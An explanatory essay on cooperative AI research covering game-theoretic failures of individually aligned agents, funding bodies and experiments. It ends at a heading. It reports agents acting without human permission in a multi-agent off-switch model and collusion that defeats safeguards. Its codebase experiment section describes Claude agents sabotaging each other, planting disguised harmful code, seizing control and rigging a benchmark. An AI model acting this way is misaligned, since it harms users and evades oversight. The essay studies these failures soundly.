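# Cooperative AI research: why aligning each AI agent to its own user may not be enough

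## What cooperative AI researchers claim, and who they are

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI can help people, organisations and machines achieve gains they can only achieve together. It draws on game theory, the social sciences and older work on systems of interacting programs. Part of the field concerns AI agents that act for different people and have to interact with one another. Its researchers claim that these interactions can go badly even when every agent does what its own user wants, and that AI safety work therefore has to cover the interactions as well as the agents.

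Suppose Ana would sell her used car for anything above £6,000 and Ben would pay up to £7,000 for it. Each asks an AI assistant to get the best price. Both would be better off with a sale at any price between those limits than with no sale. But Ana's assistant has good reason to think Ben's will understate his limit, so it discounts what Ben's assistant says and holds out for £6,900. Ben's assistant has similar reason to think Ana's will overstate her limit, so it offers no more than £6,100, and the talks end without a sale. Neither assistant disobeyed or misled its own user, and each took a gamble that its user might well have approved. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning AI agents with different actors "is insufficient to prevent conflict if those actors have ...".

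A *principal* is the person, group or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts. Ana and Ben are the principals in the car sale. *Single-principal alignment* means making one AI system act according to the values and preferences of its own principal. A situation is *multi-agent* if it involves several AI agents that affect one another, and *multi-principal* if the agents act for different principals, whose interests may differ. The car sale is both, but if Ana ran one agent to write the advertisement, another to answer enquiries and a third to book viewings, she would have a multi-agent system with a single principal.

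In a *common-interest* setting, all agents rank the possible outcomes identically. Hammond and colleagues apply this definition strictly. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have matching goals but no common interest, whereas two teammates who win or lose together do have one. Pure common interest is rare among people, since even teammates care who scores, but designers can produce it in software by giving several agents the same goal. In a *mixed-motive* setting, interests partly overlap and partly clash, as when Ana and Ben both want a sale but disagree about the price. The opposite extreme from common interest is pure conflict, such as a game of chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about.

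### The 2020 agenda

Eight researchers at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of Waterloo wrote the field's founding document, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). They defined problems of cooperation as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. They thought AI research had paid too much attention to games of pure conflict. Its famous multi-agent successes, in chess, Go, StarCraft and two-player poker, all came in such games, which are convenient because a computer can solve the two-player version efficiently and the solution holds up whatever the opponent does. But games of pure conflict are unusual. If two players have two moves each and simply rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Sorting citations by keyword, a method they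 call rough, the researchers found that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers gave about 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished the field from alignment. They describe alignment as a "vertical" problem between a human principal and a machine. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, which involve several principals whose preferences all count. Researchers in the field take the agents' basic preferences as given and study what the agents can achieve together. When alignment succeeds, the human and the machine have a pure common interest, which Dafoe and colleagues regard as an edge case among cooperation problems. On this view, a perfectly aligned assistant solves the problem between Ana and her software but not any problem between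 Ana and Ben. The agenda also included tools that help people cooperate with each other, such as machine translation, and Dafoe and colleagues wrote more about opportunity than about danger.

The skills they wanted researchers to build fall into four groups.

*Understanding* is the ability to predict what others will do and to grasp the beliefs and preferences behind it. For example, suppose two researchers are choosing a problem to work on. One strongly prefers problem C, and the other would be happy with C or D as long as they work together. If the second researcher doesn't know the first one's preference, she may guess D, and both lose the chance to collaborate.

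Even when everybody knows the payoffs, agents sometimes need *communication* to cooperate. In the game called the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who hunts it alone loses 1.2, and hunting hare brings 0 whatever the other does. A hunter who fears that the other will hunt hare will hunt hare too. One hunter can solve this by saying "stag". If the other believes it, both do best by hunting stag. Communication helps less as interests diverge, because a speaker may then gain by misleading the other, as in the car sale.

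*Commitment* deals with problems that better information cannot fix. For example, a driver wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic, and another driver would make room if the first were certain to move on and not stay in the lane. The two may understand each other perfectly, but nothing holds the first driver to the bargain once the gap has opened. Contracts, reputations and sunk costs can all hold someone to a bargain. Promises of the form "I will if you will" are the most useful and the hardest to make binding.

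*Institutions* are the conventions, norms and formal rules that make the other three easier. On a file-sharing network, for example, users may refuse to share with people who share nothing. The network's designers can later build that norm into the software by having it slow those people's service.

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that cooperative skills can do harm. Agents that cooperate well with each other may do so at the expense of outsiders, as criminals do when reputation systems let them trade on the dark web, or as bidders do when they rig an auction. The same skills also help agents coerce others. Understanding an agent includes knowing its weaknesses, learning to send messages that others believe makes it easier to lie, and a device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Researchers cannot simply remove the coercive part, because cooperation often depends on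 punishment, as it does in every enforceable contract.

They respond with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill will, on the whole, make people better off. They argue that gains from cooperation add up, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, and that in biological and cultural evolution, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones. This argument depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. If a few firms or states get skilled agents well before the rest, their gains in coercive skill do not cancel out, and the researchers leave open when the harm to outsiders outweighs the benefit. So they also propose looking for capabilities that favour cooperation over coercion. Contracts, which need everyone's consent, may be safer than devices that let one party bind itself alone. A channel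 for cheap talk may also be fairly safe, because an agent can ignore it if listening does not help.

In 2021 Dafoe and several co-authors made the case for the field to a general scientific readership in a *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", which added little theory. Rohin Shah, in *Alignment Newsletter*, summarised it as a call to stop building AI systems for settings without other agents, and to sort the work by whether AI is cooperating with AI, AI with humans, or humans with one another through AI. The comment also came with news of a foundation to fund the research. Shah, who worked at DeepMind but wrote for himself, agreed with the aims and was most hopeful about AI that improves cooperation among others. He was less sure of the method. Dafoe and his co-authors favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and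 error in each other's company, but Shah could imagine that fine-tuning a large language model on human judgments of what is cooperative would work better. Later developments have supported his doubt. Language models became the usual basis for AI agents, and Hammond and colleagues reported in 2025 that techniques by which reinforcement learning agents incentivise one another to cooperate had yet to transfer to them.

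### From capabilities to failures

The 2025 report had 44 authors, three of whom (Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson) had also co-written the 2020 agenda. The earlier group asked what agents need in order to cooperate, while Hammond and his co-authors asked how groups of agents go wrong. They added ideas from computer security and the study of complex systems to game theory, and made collusion, a caveat in 2020, a central concern.

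Their classification depends on whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed, and on whether we want the agents to cooperate. When we want cooperation and the objectives are identical, the only way to fail is *miscoordination*, in which the agents fall short of the best they could do for their shared goal. For example, two self-driving cars can each follow a sensible rule about which way to pull over and still collide if the rules differ. When we want cooperation and the objectives are mixed, the failure is *conflict*, a term used more broadly here than in ordinary speech to cover every outcome that could have been better for some party and worse for none. It includes Ana and Ben's failed sale as well as lawsuits, overfished lakes and wars. The classification leaves out fully opposed objectives when cooperation is the aim, since one agent can then gain only if another loses.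 When we don't want cooperation, the failure is *collusion*, in which AI systems work together in a way that harms others or defeats a safeguard. The standard example is pricing programs that keep prices high. Agents with identical objectives can also collude, for instance when one of them has the job of checking the other.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion, however, come from a tension between what the agents pursue and what people want from the group, and more capable agents may make them worse. Miscoordination is also the failure that best fits the case of a single principal, who might use several agents for speed or in case one breaks down. The argument that alignment is not enough therefore rests mostly on conflict, and on collusion between agents that serve different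 principals.

Seven risk factors can lead to any of these failures:

- Information asymmetries: private knowledge makes deception possible and can block agreement even between honest parties.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, can transform how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training, and competition for users, can favour agents with undesirable dispositions.
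- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another can set off feedback loops that are hard to predict.
- Commitment and trust: parties that cannot make credible promises forgo mutual gains, while the power to bind oneself also lends force to threats.
- Emergent agency: systems that are harmless one by one can, in combination, acquire capabilities or goals that none of them has alone.
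- Multi-agent security: groups of agents allow new kinds of attack, such as a swarm acting together or a breach that spreads from one agent to the next.

The authors do not present the list as complete, and they acknowledge that the factors overlap and also affect human groups. They left out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system, including failure to align it with its principal, and almost entirely neglected the benefits of having many agents, such as robustness and a wider spread of AI's gains. The report catalogues ways that systems of many agents can fail, with case studies from experiments and real events. It cannot show how often these failures will happen or whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and the authors call for new kinds of evaluation partly to learn how likely and severe the risks are. The long list of names is weaker evidence of consensus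 than it looks, because 13 of the 44 were advisors and the report carries a notice that authorship does not entail endorsement of every claim.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which published the report, is a charity that began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures. Its original mission was to support research that improves the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all. To address the worry about dual use, it has a policy of "differential progress", favouring work that advances cooperative skills more than skills useful for deception or threats. In *Chief Executive Officer*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, CAIF's stated mission is instead to "understand and control the extent to which those AI systems cooperate". That wording allows for reducing cooperation as well as increasing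 it, much as the 2025 report does.

Most of the Cooperative AI Foundation's early grants went to universities. It gave $500,000 to set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University on the game theory and decision theory of cooperating machines, and $450,000 for research at Washington and Berkeley on how language models negotiate. Another $134,175 paid for a 2023 contest in which 117 teams submitted agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive games. The foundation also supports doctoral students. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers budgets for computing and travel but no longer covers tuition or living costs.

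*CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced in September that Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK AI Security Institute, would become CAIF's first chief executive in October. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the trustees, and Lewis Hammond, lead author of the 2025 report, was research director. In the spring the trustees included Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the 2020 agenda, and Jesse Clifton, who helped to organise the 2025 report and makes grants for Macroscopic Ventures. The people who framed the claim overlap a good deal with those who fund work on it. This does not count against the claim, but it makes evidence from outside the group worth more.

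Larger institutions have since begun funding this research. In June 2026 Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, together with the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and with support from Google.org. Researchers could apply for up to $1 million to build realistic test environments, study how networks of agents behave, stress-test agents' identity and reputation systems, or find ways to monitor whole populations of agents. The partners expected to name the winners in the autumn. The text of the call, CAIF's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, repeats that focusing only on the safety and alignment of individual models is insufficient. It also acknowledges that most multi-agent systems in use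 today are teams run by a single principal, and that agents of different principals are only beginning to meet on shared infrastructure.

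## Theory: how agents loyal to their own principals can fail together

Two farms draw water from the same underground source, and each has its own AI agent running the pumps. Each agent's only aim is its own farmer's profit. The table shows the year's profits in tens of thousands of pounds, with farm A's first.

| | B pumps sparingly | B pumps freely |
|---|---|---|
| A pumps sparingly | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
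| A pumps freely | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If B's agent pumps sparingly, farm A makes 5 by pumping freely and 3 by pumping sparingly. If B's agent pumps freely, farm A makes 1 by pumping freely and nothing by pumping sparingly. Pumping freely is better for farm A in both cases, so A's agent does that. B's agent reasons the same way, and each farmer makes 1.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. The only one here is for both agents to pump freely, which gives each farmer 1. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no party can do better without another doing worse. Of the four outcomes, only the one that two perfectly loyal agents reach is off the frontier, because both farmers would prefer 3 each. Two human managers would face the same incentives, and aligning the agents does not remove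 them.

### Nearly identical interests

The farmers' interests clash sharply when one makes 5 and the other nothing, but agents whose interests are closer may fail just as badly. In a passage headed "Alignment is Not Enough", Hammond and colleagues write that even capable, aligned agents with "arbitrarily similar objectives" may produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes".

The *traveller's dilemma*, a game that the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994, illustrates the problem. An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner's AI agent, separately, to claim a whole number of pounds from 2 to 100. It pays both owners the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the owner whose agent claimed less gets £2 more and the other gets £2 less. The two payments never differ by more than £4.

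If both agents claim 100, both owners get £100. But an agent that expects a claim of 100 does better with 99, which brings its owner £101. The other agent, expecting 99, does better with 98, which brings its owner £100. The best reply to any claim above 2 is to go one pound lower. This stops only at 2, because an agent that claims more than 2 against a claim of 2 gets nothing. Claims of 2 and 2 are therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each owner gets £98 less than if both agents had claimed 100.

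If the airline raises the ceiling to £1 million, the payments still never differ by more than £4, but the equilibrium costs each owner £999,998. Raising the ceiling further makes the owners' interests as similar as we like, relative to the sums at stake, while the loss grows without limit. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proves the general result with a rescaled version of this game.

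The result holds even when the agents' objectives are nearly identical, because equilibrium depends on comparisons between neighbouring claims, where the agents always disagree about who should get the extra £2. If their objectives were identical, so that both cared only about the owners' combined payment, neither would gain by undercutting, and one message proposing a claim of 100 would be enough to coordinate them.

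The argument depends on three strong assumptions. The agents play only once, so neither can punish the other later. They cannot make a binding agreement, although a fine of slightly more than £1 for undercutting would be enough to protect the £100. They also play the equilibrium, which requires each to expect the other to follow the reasoning to the end. Two agents that stopped after three or four steps would lose their owners only a few pounds, so more thorough reasoning leads to a worse outcome in this game. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents actually play this way. The claim is also only that such outcomes *may* occur. One family of games is enough to prove that, but not to show how common such games are.

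### Separating alignment from cooperation

In a *delegation game*, each principal hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents then play against each other. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway, worth 6 to each, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Ideally each would get 6, but they cannot both have the motorway to themselves. The best average they can reach is 4, with one car on each road. In equilibrium, both take the motorway and get 3. The drop from 6 to 4 comes from conflicting interests, and the drop from 4 to 3 comes from a failure to cooperate.

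Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each for a different kind of failure. They first shift and rescale each utility function to a standard size, because the same preferences can be expressed on different numerical scales. Below, uᵢ is agent i's rescaled utility, ûᵢ is its principal's, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of a difference.

- *Individual alignment*, IAᵢ = 1 − ½‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖, is 1 when agent and principal have the same preferences and 0 when they have opposite ones.
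- *Individual capability*, ICᵢ = 1 − εᵢ, is the share of the distance between its worst and best possible replies that the agent achieves, given what the others do.
- *Collective alignment*, CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ)‖μ − uᵢ‖, compares each agent with an imaginary one, whose utility is μ, that cares only about the group's total. The weight mᵢ is the strength of agent i's preferences before rescaling.
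- *Collective capability*, CC, is the largest share δ for which the agents' average payoff reaches w_ε + δ(w\* − w₀). Here w\* is the best possible average, w₀ the worst average in any Nash equilibrium, and w_ε the worst when agents make errors of size ε.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff, ŵ, can fall short of its best possible value, ŵ\*:

ŵ\* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R

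There are n principals, m̂ᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how we measure size. r\* converts the agents' units into the principals', and R corrects for cases where different pairs need different conversions. If every agent has exactly its principal's utility function and makes no mistakes, the bound reduces to (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀). Alignment is not enough in the sense that it does not remove this term. In the two-farm example, CC is 0, so the bound is 3 − 1 = 2, which is exactly what each farmer loses.

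Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each, held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals did better as any of the four measures rose, and in these small games alignment mattered more than capability. So similar interests usually help, and the traveller's dilemma is an extreme case. But the framework defines collective capability by how well the agents end up doing, so a low score shows that they failed to cooperate without explaining why.

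### Agents that accept correction one at a time

Like alignment, corrigibility may be a safety property that a group can lack even when each of its members has it. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models an agent that can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. If the agent is unsure whether its action would be good and the human always decides correctly, waiting is at least as good as acting, because the human will block the action only if it is harmful.

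*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends this to several agents and a human who sometimes errs. Suppose an agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is. A single agent then defers if μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, so it defers when it is uncertain enough, given how error-prone the human is.

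In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same marketing manager. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, and σ and β are both 1. If either agent were the only one, it would wait for the manager's permission, since it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. If both wait, the first expects 0.39 and the second 0.40. But the first expects 0.41 if it launches without permission while the second waits. If the first launches, the second expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. By waiting, each agent risks letting the manager run only the other's campaign, which it thinks would lose money. In the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises, both launch without permission, although both would expect to do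 better if both waited.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the value of the joint action is the sum of the separate values, because the other agent's contribution then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options and cancels out. In their model, the proof works for any number of agents. But small departures from a simple sum can break the result. If μ is 0.4 and running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects the other to act puts its own contribution at 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5, and stops deferring.

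The margins in the advertising example are thin, and the result depends largely on the manager's errors. If the manager always chose the best available option, waiting would never leave either agent worse off. The result also covers multiple agents but only one principal, the manager. Everyone receives the same actual payoff, and the agents differ only in their beliefs. In an earlier version, Agrawal and colleagues included a cyber crisis between two nations. Each nation's agent gets 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act, while an agent that acts alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the danger is mutual suspicion, as in the Stag Hunt. They offered this as an illustration that their theorems don't cover, and they leave settings with several principals to future work.

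Designers may also be able to prevent the problem by giving agents suitable uncertainty about which game they are in and suitable beliefs about the human. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) shows that this makes agents defer in some cases.

### Should single-agent alignment come first?

One could respond that researchers should still solve single-agent alignment first. If an agent does not serve its principal, skill at cooperating with other agents may only help it pursue the wrong goal. The theorem on delegation games supports this, because misalignment adds its own term to the bound however well the agents cooperate. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the single-agent problem is simpler and far from solved.

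But aligning each agent with its own principal does not guarantee that the agents will cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues prove that their four measures are independent. Whatever values three of them take, the fourth can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the game.

In the 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued for more work on the relations between systems. The post contains several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, companies run by AI managers trade increasingly with each other and expand production until they have used up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that these companies sounded misaligned in the ordinary sense. He argued that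 a manager loyal to its shareholders would also compete hard, but would spend the proceeds on what they wanted and would work on securing oxygen if it ran short. He also asked why a loyal manager would not explain the situation openly to its board and seek people's help in avoiding the disaster.

Critch replied that the boards would tell their AI managers to stop checking in, because a company that paused for instructions would fall behind its rivals. Each board would want its rivals to slow down but would not do so alone. If that is right, competition can erode alignment even after researchers know how to achieve it. Critch added that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI do what they want, so an extra researcher would do more good by working on bargaining between companies. That argument depends on the companies succeeding in controlling their AI.

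### Would capable agents bargain their way out?

Another participant in the same discussion suggested that people with aligned agents could ask those agents to design cooperative ones. More directly, the agents could make a deal themselves whenever all their principals would gain from it.

The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic version of this idea. If property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will make every deal that benefits them all, whoever holds the rights at first. In practice, finding the other parties, negotiating and enforcing terms all cost money. Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, suggests that AI agents could make such bargaining practical across a whole society. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He also advised on the 2025 report. *The Coasean Singularity*, written by economists, likewise predicts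 that agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs in digital markets. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) envisions agents that "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf".

This is a serious answer for the two farms. If a contract and a pair of water meters used to cost more than the £40,000 the farmers could gain between them, cheap agents could make the deal worthwhile. There are two main replies.

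The first concerns private information. Hammond and colleagues rely on a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, and either might turn out to value the good more. Then no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale every time one would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidises it. In the car sale, Ana's limit was £6,000 and Ben's was £7,000. If each knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from £4,000 to £9,000, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least £1,250 above the seller's. Ben's limit is only £1,000 above Ana's, so they make no deal.

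The theorem already assumes that bargaining takes no time, effort or money, so reducing these does not avoid the problem. Making both sides cleverer does not avoid it either, because each still has an incentive to misstate its limit. But the loss in this example is modest, since the missed sales are the ones with the least to gain, and the best procedure still captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains on average. Private information explains why some deals fail, but it does not imply that most will.

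The second reply is that the parties also have to keep the deal. After the two farms agree to pump sparingly, each can still gain 2 by breaking the agreement. Courts and meters can enforce the deal between farms, so the bargaining objection is strong wherever contracts are enforceable. It is much weaker between states. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that fear of Russia's growing power helped push Germany into the First World War. A credible Russian promise not to expand might have prevented the war, but Russia had no way to make one.

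Critch and Christiano are closer than they appear. Critch agreed that his stories describe failures of bargaining, and Christiano thought it important to consider what treaties aligned machines would try to arrange. Critch expected the bargaining to fail without substantial new bargaining research, and guessed that Christiano expected it to succeed. It is reasonable to ask aligned agents to design the solution, but this helps only if people ask before the agents have done the damage or locked themselves into incompatible positions.

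### One agent for everyone

Ana and Ben could perhaps avoid the problem of rival agents by sharing one. A single agent running both farms could choose 3 each, but it would also have to decide how to weigh Ana's interests against Ben's.

Suppose the agent maximises the sum of the two farmers' utilities. With the original numbers, it chooses the outcome that gives each farmer 3, for a total of 6. Now multiply farmer A's utilities by ten. A's preferences are unchanged, but the agent now has A pump freely while B spares, because 50 + 0 is more than 30 + 3. The farmers' preferences don't determine how to weigh one farmer's utility against the other's, so somebody has to choose the weights. The same difficulty appears among separate agents. Sourbut and colleagues show that perfect alignment and capability guarantee the principals an outcome on the Pareto frontier, but not the one with the highest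 total, unless the agents also give the principals the right relative weights.

Voting avoids the exchange rate, but it may not produce a clear winner. If three principals rank three plans ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever plan the agent picks, a majority of its principals would prefer the same alternative.

A shared agent also has to learn what people want, and each person may gain by exaggerating. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers every voluntary procedure, including one in which a neutral mediator hears both sides in secret, so sharing an agent would not by itself ensure that Ana and Ben's sale goes through. Rivals would first have to agree to hand over control. A shared agent seems least useful in the most dangerous conflicts and most useful where people already trust a common institution.

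### Commitment and transparency

The remaining remedies keep the agents separate but change what they can promise and what they can see. One idea is to let agents read each other's code. Suppose each farmer submits a program that pumps sparingly if the other farmer's program is identical to it, and pumps freely otherwise. When both farmers submit this program, each gets 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program pumps freely and the farmer who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so sparing use is an equilibrium even in a single round. Game theorists have studied such conditional commitments since the 1980s.

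Requiring identical programs is fragile, since a single differing character would prevent cooperation. An agent could instead run copies of the other agent and see what they do. Either way, each side needs proof that the program it inspected is the one that will run. Hammond and colleagues note that reading other agents' code has not yet had practical applications.

Transparency could also help with private information. If Ana's agent could prove its real limit without letting Ben's agent use the proof to push the price down, the two could make the sale that bluffing had prevented. The theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes that nobody can verify what the parties say about themselves.

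*Safe Pareto improvements* reduce the harm from failed negotiations rather than preventing the failures. Suppose two firms' agents are negotiating over a patent, and if neither gives way, a lawsuit will cost each firm £1 million. The firms could agree beforehand to replace any lawsuit with arbitration that would reach the same verdict at a tenth of the cost. The agents must still negotiate as though failure would cost £1 million, because otherwise they might concede less and fail more often. So each firm tells its agent to act on an objective slightly different from the firm's own. If both agents comply, neither firm can end up worse off than without the agreement, and the firms can know this without predicting who will win or how often the talks will fail. But each firm must be able to check what the other has told its agent.

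The same power to commit makes threats more effective, as the 2020 agenda warned. Suppose farm A's agent can bind itself and B's cannot. A's agent announces that it will pump sparingly 40% of the time if B always does, and will otherwise always pump freely. B gets 1.2 on average by giving in and 1 by refusing, so it gives in, and A gets 4.2 on average. This is extortion, even though both do better than 1 each and the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other arrangement would raise A's average without lowering B's. If both agents can bind themselves, each has a reason to do so first, and if they make incompatible demands at the same time, both may have to carry out their threats.

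Hammond and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the commitments that agents can make and ensuring that people can intervene where the stakes are high. But some commitments are credible only because nobody can intervene. A human override that could stop an agent from carrying out a disastrous threat could also let a principal back out of a useful promise, and the other side knows this when it decides whether to trust the agent.

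## Controlled experiments with interacting AI agents

Agents built on language models may not reason the way game theory assumes, so researchers put several of them into a shared situation and record what happens. The 2025 report relied on a few such experiments, which used models that are now several generations old.

Hammond and colleagues ran one such experiment. They trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following American driving rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian ones. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, and each acted as it was trained to, so this was miscoordination. But the researchers had chosen conventions that clash, and the models had no chance to agree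 on a rule first.

The report also cited GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built three versions of it for *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time. If each takes 12, the lake refills to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the agents empty it in the third.

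Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and the best, GPT-4o, made the resource last for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. Most models never managed it. Several used up everything in the first month, which left each agent with 20 tons when it could have had 120 over the year. Even a purely selfish agent would have wanted the lake to last. The researchers traced most failures to agents not working out the long-term effects of their catches, so GovSim measured competence more than conflicts of interest. In a variation that came closer to conflict, the researchers gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a sustainable catch, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell to 33%.

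CAIF and Google DeepMind sponsored a broader test of mixed-motive play, the 2024 Concordia contest. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe how 25 teams submitted agents to haggle over fruit, organise a strike or negotiate an alliance between villages, in scenarios the agents had not met before. The agents scored 0.426 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and did markedly worse where they had to persuade others or discourage antisocial behaviour. The score is a poor guide to current agents because every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, which sometimes produced nothing relevant.

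### Newer models in familiar games

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in the GovSim lake scenario. He added a rule that an agent must obtain seven units of fish each round or drop out for good, so his results are not directly comparable with the original ones. Even when the lake could comfortably feed all five agents, groups got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs.

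*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 classic games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the two farms' pumping decisions. The models scored similarly on coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability.

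The models also differed in the last round, when there is no future cooperation to protect and equilibrium reasoning predicts that both sides will *defect*, or make the selfish move. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro usually cooperated until the ninth round but never in the tenth. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar contrast between Claude 4.6, which kept cooperating with generous partners to the end, and GPT-5.2, which reliably defected.

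An agent that cooperates with a cooperative partner in the last round earns 3 points, when defecting would have earned it 5. That is good for the pair but leaves the agent's own principal with less, so a high cooperation rate does not show that an agent is serving its principal well. Affonso's figures for the strongest models are also rough, because those models played only against simple fixed strategies and once in each pairing.

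### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to a clash between principals. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents did not know about each other at first. Only one version could end up in use, so the agents' instructions were incompatible. Anthropic observed them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

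All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work. Some runs ended when one agent took control by force, and others when all but one gave up. In the rest, the agents either agreed to a truce or never resolved the conflict.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or not at all, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the strongest, ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that the others were following conflicting orders, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

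This is weaker evidence than it may appear that aligning each agent to its own user is not enough. Someone who asks for a program in a new language does not usually want their agent to sabotage a colleague's work to get it. The sabotage was partly a failure to understand what the user wanted, which is an ordinary alignment problem. Christiano made a similar objection to Critch's stories about companies. But the three users' requests were still incompatible, so even perfectly considerate agents could not have met them all.

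Several Mythos 5 runs show how hard that is to resolve. The agents agreed to a "bake-off" to compare the versions' performance and keep the winner. In one run, the agent writing in Rust, a language known for speed, reasoned that Rust would probably win and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own version. The losing agents accepted the result and handed over the codebase.

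The agents cooperated successfully by replacing a destructive fight with a procedure they all accepted. But the losers gave up what their users had told them to do, and no user had agreed to let a contest decide. One could argue that a fair chance of winning was better for their users than endless sabotage, but that argument is weaker when a rival chose the test, and weaker still when the agent could have stopped and asked its user. Anthropic counted any ending that all the agents agreed to as a truce, so the 98% figure does not measure how many users would have been satisfied.

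### Sellers and committees

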